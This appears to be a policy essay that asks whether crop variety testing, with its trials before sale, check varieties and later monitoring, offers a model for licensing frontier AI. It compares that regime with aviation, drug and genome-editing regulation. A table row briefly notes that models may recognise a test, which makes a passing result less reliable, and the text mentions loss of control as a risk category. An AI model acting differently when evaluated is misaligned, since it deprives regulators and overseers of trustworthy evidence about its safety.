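Those who prefer disclosure to licensing argue that officials don't yet know what to require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A seed office's yield standard can stay useful for years, but a rule that named particular AI tests might be out of date before companies finished complying.

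Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, goes further in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), arguing that tests are too unreliable to support rules for market access. He would have the federal testing centre identify the industry's best safety practices in each category of risk. A model that matched them would earn protection from state-law liability in that category, so companies would compete on safety.

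His plan has two problems. If tests are too unreliable for a regulator, it is doubtful that a referee could use them to decide which models are safest. Best practice is also a standard that changes with the field, like a check variety, so the safest model of a dangerous generation would get the protection. People harmed by that model could then lose their claims under state law, even though a lawsuit is the main remedy under disclosure for people who weren't part of the sale.

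Liability without such a shelter suits many ordinary faults. It costs nothing until something goes wrong, and it makes the developer weigh harm to outsiders. It works less well for very large harms, because a company with 500 million dollars in revenue couldn't pay for attacks that caused 15 billion dollars in damage. Victims would also have to show which model the attackers had used. Compulsory insurance would help cover the damages, but an insurer facing losses on that scale would probably want to test each model first, so the developer would still need approval, from an insurer instead of an official.

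The other main objection to licensing is regulatory capture, where regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who said the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had made the same point a year earlier, when it told Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

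The objection that approval favours established companies has force, since established sellers have profited from approved lists of other products, as dealers in power tillers did in Bangladesh. A revenue threshold would partly address this by exempting small developers, but it would also exempt any small developer whose model is dangerous. Competition can also be weak where approval isn't required. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that two companies, Corteva and Bayer, supplied seed for about 72 per cent of American maize land between 2018 and 2020, although ordinary varieties don't have to be listed before sale in the United States. Patents, mergers and the cost of getting engineered traits approved all contributed to this concentration.

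Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules, which is how SB 53 lost its audits. Those audits would have given outsiders a regular look at OpenAI's safeguards, though not before 2030.

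## Whether the argument from crops to AI holds

Disclosure and lawsuits give little protection to people who never bought the model that harmed them. That is a reason to consider compulsory testing, and seed law could serve as evidence that such testing works. The argument would run:

1. Variety regimes combine independent comparison before sale, gradual exposure and later monitoring.
2. That combination has produced better results than its absence, at an acceptable cost in delay.
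3. Frontier models resemble crop varieties in the respects that made the combination work.
4. Governments should therefore adopt the combination for frontier models.

The argument depends most on the claim that AI models resemble crop varieties, and that claim also faces the most serious objections. The conclusion needs separate support, because a regime can suit AI and still be worse than some alternative.

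### What seed regimes contain

It is hard to find a country whose seed law contains all three parts of the combination. German law relies on the slow multiplication of seed to make exposure gradual, and in Britain a levy board with no power over sales does much of the monitoring. A critic could fairly say that the term "regime" groups together several separate practices and a biological constraint.

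Farmers get the protection whoever provides it. *A model-based approach to assist variety evaluation in sunflower crop* (2017) describes a French system with two years of trials before release and two more years afterwards, which the farm advisory services use. The trials before release normally record only flowering date, height, seed moisture at harvest, yield and oil content. The paper proposes feeding extra measurements of each new variety into a computer model of the crop to estimate how the variety would perform in conditions the trials didn't cover.

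The three parts work together in practice, but the law doesn't create all of them. A legislature that copied only the text of a seed law to regulate AI would leave out gradual exposure, which happens with seed because of its biology and wouldn't happen automatically with AI models.

Some people in the seed trade doubt that the stages should stay separate. Seed World's *Why the “Plant Breeding Pipeline” is the Wrong Model for Canada* says that anyone designing Canada's seed system today would "probably not" build the present one. It recommends passing data continuously between breeding, testing, registration and commercial use. This is a criticism of the handovers between stages, and a continuous system would still need someone other than the breeder to compare varieties.

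### Whether farmers did better

Nobody has directly tested whether compulsory trials leave farmers better off. The records of the United States, Bangladesh and Turkey don't settle the question, because many things besides seed law affected their harvests.

The benefit of the comparison itself is easier to estimate. If an office lists the best candidates from its trials, they will outyield the average candidate by about

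$$G = i\,h\,\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true yields, and $h$ is the correlation between trial results and true yields. $i$ is how far above average the selected group scored, in standard deviations, and is 1.40 if the office takes the best fifth. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.4 tonnes per hectare. With the invented variances used earlier for trial plans, three seasons at ten sites give $h$ = 0.87 and a gain of 0.49 tonnes per hectare, about 6 per cent of an eight-tonne crop. One season gives a gain of 0.41 tonnes per hectare.

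Breeders' own trials would capture some of this gain, and a voluntary list also captures some if growers follow it. There is therefore good evidence for independent trials with published results, but weaker evidence for banning unlisted varieties. The delay is also generally hard to justify, since an extra season of testing seldom brings enough benefit to make up for it.

The ban is easiest to justify where a family can't survive one failed crop, or where the seed harms people other than the buyer. The second case is the closest to frontier AI.

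### How models differ from varieties

Some of the differences between models and varieties weaken the argument for testing. Others strengthen it but make the tests harder to carry out.

| Difference | Effect on the case for testing | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve in jumps | Stronger, because older models are a poor guide to new ones, though delay costs users more | Big gains are easy to measure, but tests go out of date |
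| A dangerous model harms strangers | Stronger, because buyers have little reason to avoid it | Testers have to predict what attackers and defenders will do |
| Nobody agrees on a limit for catastrophic risk | Weaker for a pass-or-fail approval | Testers can measure abilities but not the chance of disaster |
| Developers can change a model after approval | Weaker for a single test before release | Testers have to repeat their work |
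| Models may recognise a test | Weaker, because a pass is less reliable | Testers also need evidence from real use |
| A company can withdraw a hosted model within a day | Weaker for ordinary faults | Little effect |

### Progress in jumps

Breeding has raised European wheat yields by about 0.84 per cent a year, or a little over 3 per cent in four years. Amodei writes that over a similar period AI models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, reports scores on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 32 per cent, when guessing would score 25. Google's Gemini Ultra later scored 90 per cent, level with human specialists.

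A check variety is useful partly because crops improve slowly. A new wheat resembles the wheats already on sale in nearly everything the trial doesn't measure, so farmers' experience with the old ones covers many of the gaps. The Lenape potato shows the risk of breeding in something unfamiliar, in that case genes from a wild relative. A frontier model with abilities that no earlier model had is more like Lenape than like an ordinary new wheat, so it needs more testing.

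Jumps in AI performance do make gains easier to confirm. European wheat trials can reliably confirm a gain only after four to nine years of average progress. A rise from 32 to 90 per cent on 1,000 exam questions is more than thirty times its standard error, so a tester could confirm it in an afternoon.

Some jumps in what a model can do also come from steady improvement at the separate steps of a task. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps, all of which a model must get right. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it completes the attack in 11 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent a step it completes 35 per cent, and at 95 per cent it completes 60 per cent. A tester who recorded only finished attacks would see the danger appear suddenly, but scoring each step would give earlier warning. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a model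 can't recover from a mistake, but it is a good reason to test the parts of a dangerous task as well as the whole.

### Harm to people who didn't buy

A bad wheat variety mostly costs its grower a season's income and rarely harms the neighbours, whereas the main concern with AI is harm to people other than its users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) contrasts AI with the regulation of seat belts and tobacco, where people can do much to reduce their own risk. Individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society in the same way.

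This is the best argument for requiring permission to release a frontier model, and it is stronger than any argument in ordinary seed law. It also makes testing harder, because a tester can't measure the harm directly, as a field trial measures lost grain in tonnes. A tester who finds that a model can break into 30 per cent of practice systems has measured an ability, and the harm depends on who gets the model and how well their targets have prepared.

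On the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the law professor Alta Charo distinguishes hazards from risks (Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz). A hazard is something that can go wrong, and the risk also depends on how likely it is to cause harm in a particular use. Model testers mostly measure hazards, but a regulator has to decide about risks.

Pesticides resemble AI more than wheat varieties do in that they can harm people and animals outside the field. An American manufacturer needs the Environmental Protection Agency's permission to sell a pesticide, and a separate permit to test an unregistered one. Applicants for the testing permit have to report any harm that earlier tests showed to other plants, animals and insects near the site. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses this permit as a precedent for checking AI models before companies use them internally. *The California Report on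 Frontier AI Policy* says pesticide law strikes a good balance, with later re-evaluation, conditional registration and emergency exemptions. But it warns that governments can confine pesticides to a place more easily than computing.

### No agreed limit for catastrophe

A seed office can set a standard for yield by comparing a candidate with the varieties farmers already grow. If the standard is slightly wrong, farmers lose a little grain and the office adjusts the standard. No similar standard exists for the chance that a model helps cause a catastrophe. State laws in California, New York and Illinois define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but leave developers to set the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous. Even when a threshold is written down, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it, as OpenAI and the Midas Project did over autonomy.

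Drug regulators have less trouble because they know most of what can go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which researchers have studied for decades and which occurs often enough in trials for ordinary statistics to work. They doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to the worst outcomes from AI, or even list them. Testers can also fail to anticipate the disaster that happens. For example, bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

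A regulator could not realistically confirm from experience that its approvals kept the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. If a government accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per model, it would need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that its approvals met this limit. At ten releases a year, that would take 3,000 years. When deaths take too long to count, drug regulators often use a substitute measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks. They can check that measure against what later happens to patients, but an AI regulator has no record of catastrophes against which to check a model's score on a hacking test.

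Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of choosing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine AI ending the world. A regulator can reasonably compare models, require safeguards when an ability appears, and refuse a model whose developer can't explain a serious failure, all without knowing the exact probability of catastrophe. But these rules rest on officials' judgement, and officials would mislead the public if they presented a pass as a measurement of safety, as though it were like meeting a yield standard.

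### Other precedents for AI testing

No published proposal appears to use crop variety testing as a model for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* reviews 55 analogies for AI, none of them a crop variety, though it doesn't claim to be complete. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND report, considers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The parallels drawn here between variety trials and AI testing are therefore this reference's own, and specialists in the two fields haven't yet examined them.

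*Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* (Powles and Yusoff, 2024) makes the nearest published proposal, recommending Australia's gene technology regulator as a model for regulating AI. The regulator must approve every use of gene technology, and it consults widely before anyone releases an engineered organism into the environment. But it judges risk to people and the environment, not whether a new crop is better than those farmers already have.

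### Aircraft

Amodei prefers a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under his proposal, outside testers would examine powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only on those grounds. He expects that the comparison may stop fitting when the strongest systems resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft.

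*Certified Safe* describes a similar scheme in detail. A developer would need permission before training a model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list requirements and agree with the developer on an experiment to check each one. The developer could release the model once it passed them all. A seed office, by contrast, doesn't oversee conventional breeding and sees a variety only when the breeder has finished it.

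Aviation also has an absolute standard for disaster. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't test for that long, so they calculate the failure rate instead. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends layers of protection for AI too, but multiplying their failure rates works only if the layers fail independently, and one clever attack might get past several of them together.

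American commercial aviation has an impressive safety record. *Certified Safe* reports two deaths between 2010 and its publication, with over ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, though the airliner's design did not cause the crash.

Crop varieties are closer to AI models than airliners are, both in the number of products and in the pace of replacement. Manufacturers launch a new airliner type every few years, while German breeders apply to list some 900 farm-crop varieties a year. Aircraft certification also has trouble with new products that are mostly old ones. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a change to a design from 1967, and Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. New flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Comparing a new AI model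 with last year's could mislead officials in the same way, by drawing their attention away from what has changed.

### Medicines

Drug approval exists partly because a company tested a drug for the wrong things. In 1937 an American firm, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of a drug for strep infections after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress passed a law requiring evidence of safety before sale. The Ohio trials of the Lenape potato also did not test for toxicity.

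Drug approval has some features that variety testing lacks. Trials start with a few people and grow, and a company has to show that its product is safe as well as useful. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies do more testing when a regulator sets the standard, and that they want to stay on good terms with the regulator because their newest drugs earn the most. The incentive to stay on good terms could be strong in AI too, because a company releases several models a year and would need approval for each.

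AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes companies produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise pay for. The report argues that drug approval is a better model for finished applications, such as a tool for diagnosing disease, because testers can check for a particular benefit and harm. It finds financial regulation more helpful for the underlying AI models, since that deals with risks that spread through a whole system. Approving only finished applications would leave a gap, because the four risks on Amodei's list come largely from the underlying model, and criminals won't submit their tools for approval.

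In crop trials, a new wheat normally has to improve on the wheats already listed, while American law doesn't require a new drug to beat the drugs already on sale. Comparing candidates with existing products suits a market where new products arrive often and each is only a little better, and seed offices do it for hundreds of candidates at once. Drug approval takes too long to suit AI, since Amodei puts the typical passage through the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years.

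Drug regulators are also weaker after they approve a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors and insurers can still refuse a drug they distrust. Agronomists, millers and voluntary lists provide a similar check on seed, but AI has fewer such checks.

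### Genome editing

Microsoft asked outside experts to write case studies of eight fields, including one by Charo and Andy Greenfield on genome editing. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* concludes that risk limits are hard to define in the abstract and become clearer once someone applies a technology to a particular use. As Charo explains in the podcast, American agencies regulate the products of genome editing, not the technique. A new drug needs approval before sale, while a food similar to existing foods can usually be sold without approval, and officials can take the food off the market later if a problem appears.

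This approach fits a general-purpose technology, and it matches scrutiny to novelty better than seed listing does. Seed listing puts a near-copy of a familiar wheat through the same two or three years of trials as a very unusual one. The EU is moving towards a graded system for gene-edited plants, and the system's lighter route opens in mid-2028, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations*.

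Regulating each use of AI separately has a serious weakness when the danger lies in a model's general ability. Officials who license a hospital's AI tool have no such control over an attacker who uses the same model. Charo's own field also has products that don't clearly belong to one agency. For example, American officials took a long time to decide who should regulate mosquitoes edited so that they can't spread dengue fever. Microsoft also has an interest in the answer, because it sells AI and rules for particular uses would leave the models themselves less restricted.

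Variety testing assesses a product before anyone knows every use farmers will make of it, which is an advantage for general-purpose AI models. But Seed World's *The Regulation Race Is Redrawing Seed Innovation* (2026) reports the industry's worry that even light data requirements will overwhelm regulators when breeders edit many varieties at once, and that small firms will suffer most. Developers can alter an AI model far faster than breeders can edit wheat, so testing every version separately would become unworkable sooner.

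### From resemblance to adoption

Even if frontier models resembled crop varieties closely enough, governments might do better to regulate something else. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Inspectors could then look at a company's security, its training methods and the models it keeps for internal use. This is the strongest alternative to a seed list because inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether each update was a new product, which is the hardest question in listing AI models.

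Regulating companies can't replace testing models, however. A careful company can still train a dangerous model, and inspectors have to examine its models to know whether its procedures work. A small developer can also build a dangerous model by modifying one with published weights. Seed law regulates firms as well as products. Britain, for example, licenses seed merchants. Carpenter and Ezell make the same point about other industries, where approval exists alongside liability and other rules.

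A government also has to be able to enforce the rules. Vermeer thinks controls like those on nuclear technology could suit AI if dangerous systems need large resources and physical equipment that officials can monitor. If such systems become widely accessible, he thinks genetic engineering is a better precedent. Developers now train frontier models in large data centres that few companies can afford and that officials could find, so approval looks workable as long as this remains true.

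Developers could still move to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell describe how Europe's drug regulators started with easier standards than America's but moved towards the stricter ones. Drug companies wanted access to the American market, though, whereas a developer that publishes its model's weights may not need a country's permission to reach users there.

Waiting for better tests also has a precedent in US drug law. The government could remove dangerous drugs from 1906 and required evidence of safety before sale from 1938, but it did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell see this as a reason to let AI regulation develop through experiment, but they accept that a severe enough disaster might leave no chance to learn from it. Microsoft's experts warn that early design choices are hard to undo. A fixed limit on catastrophic risk would be such a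 choice, and seed law does not help set one. But governments have tested hundreds of new crop varieties a year against those already on sale, and they could begin testing AI models this way before anyone agrees on the limit.
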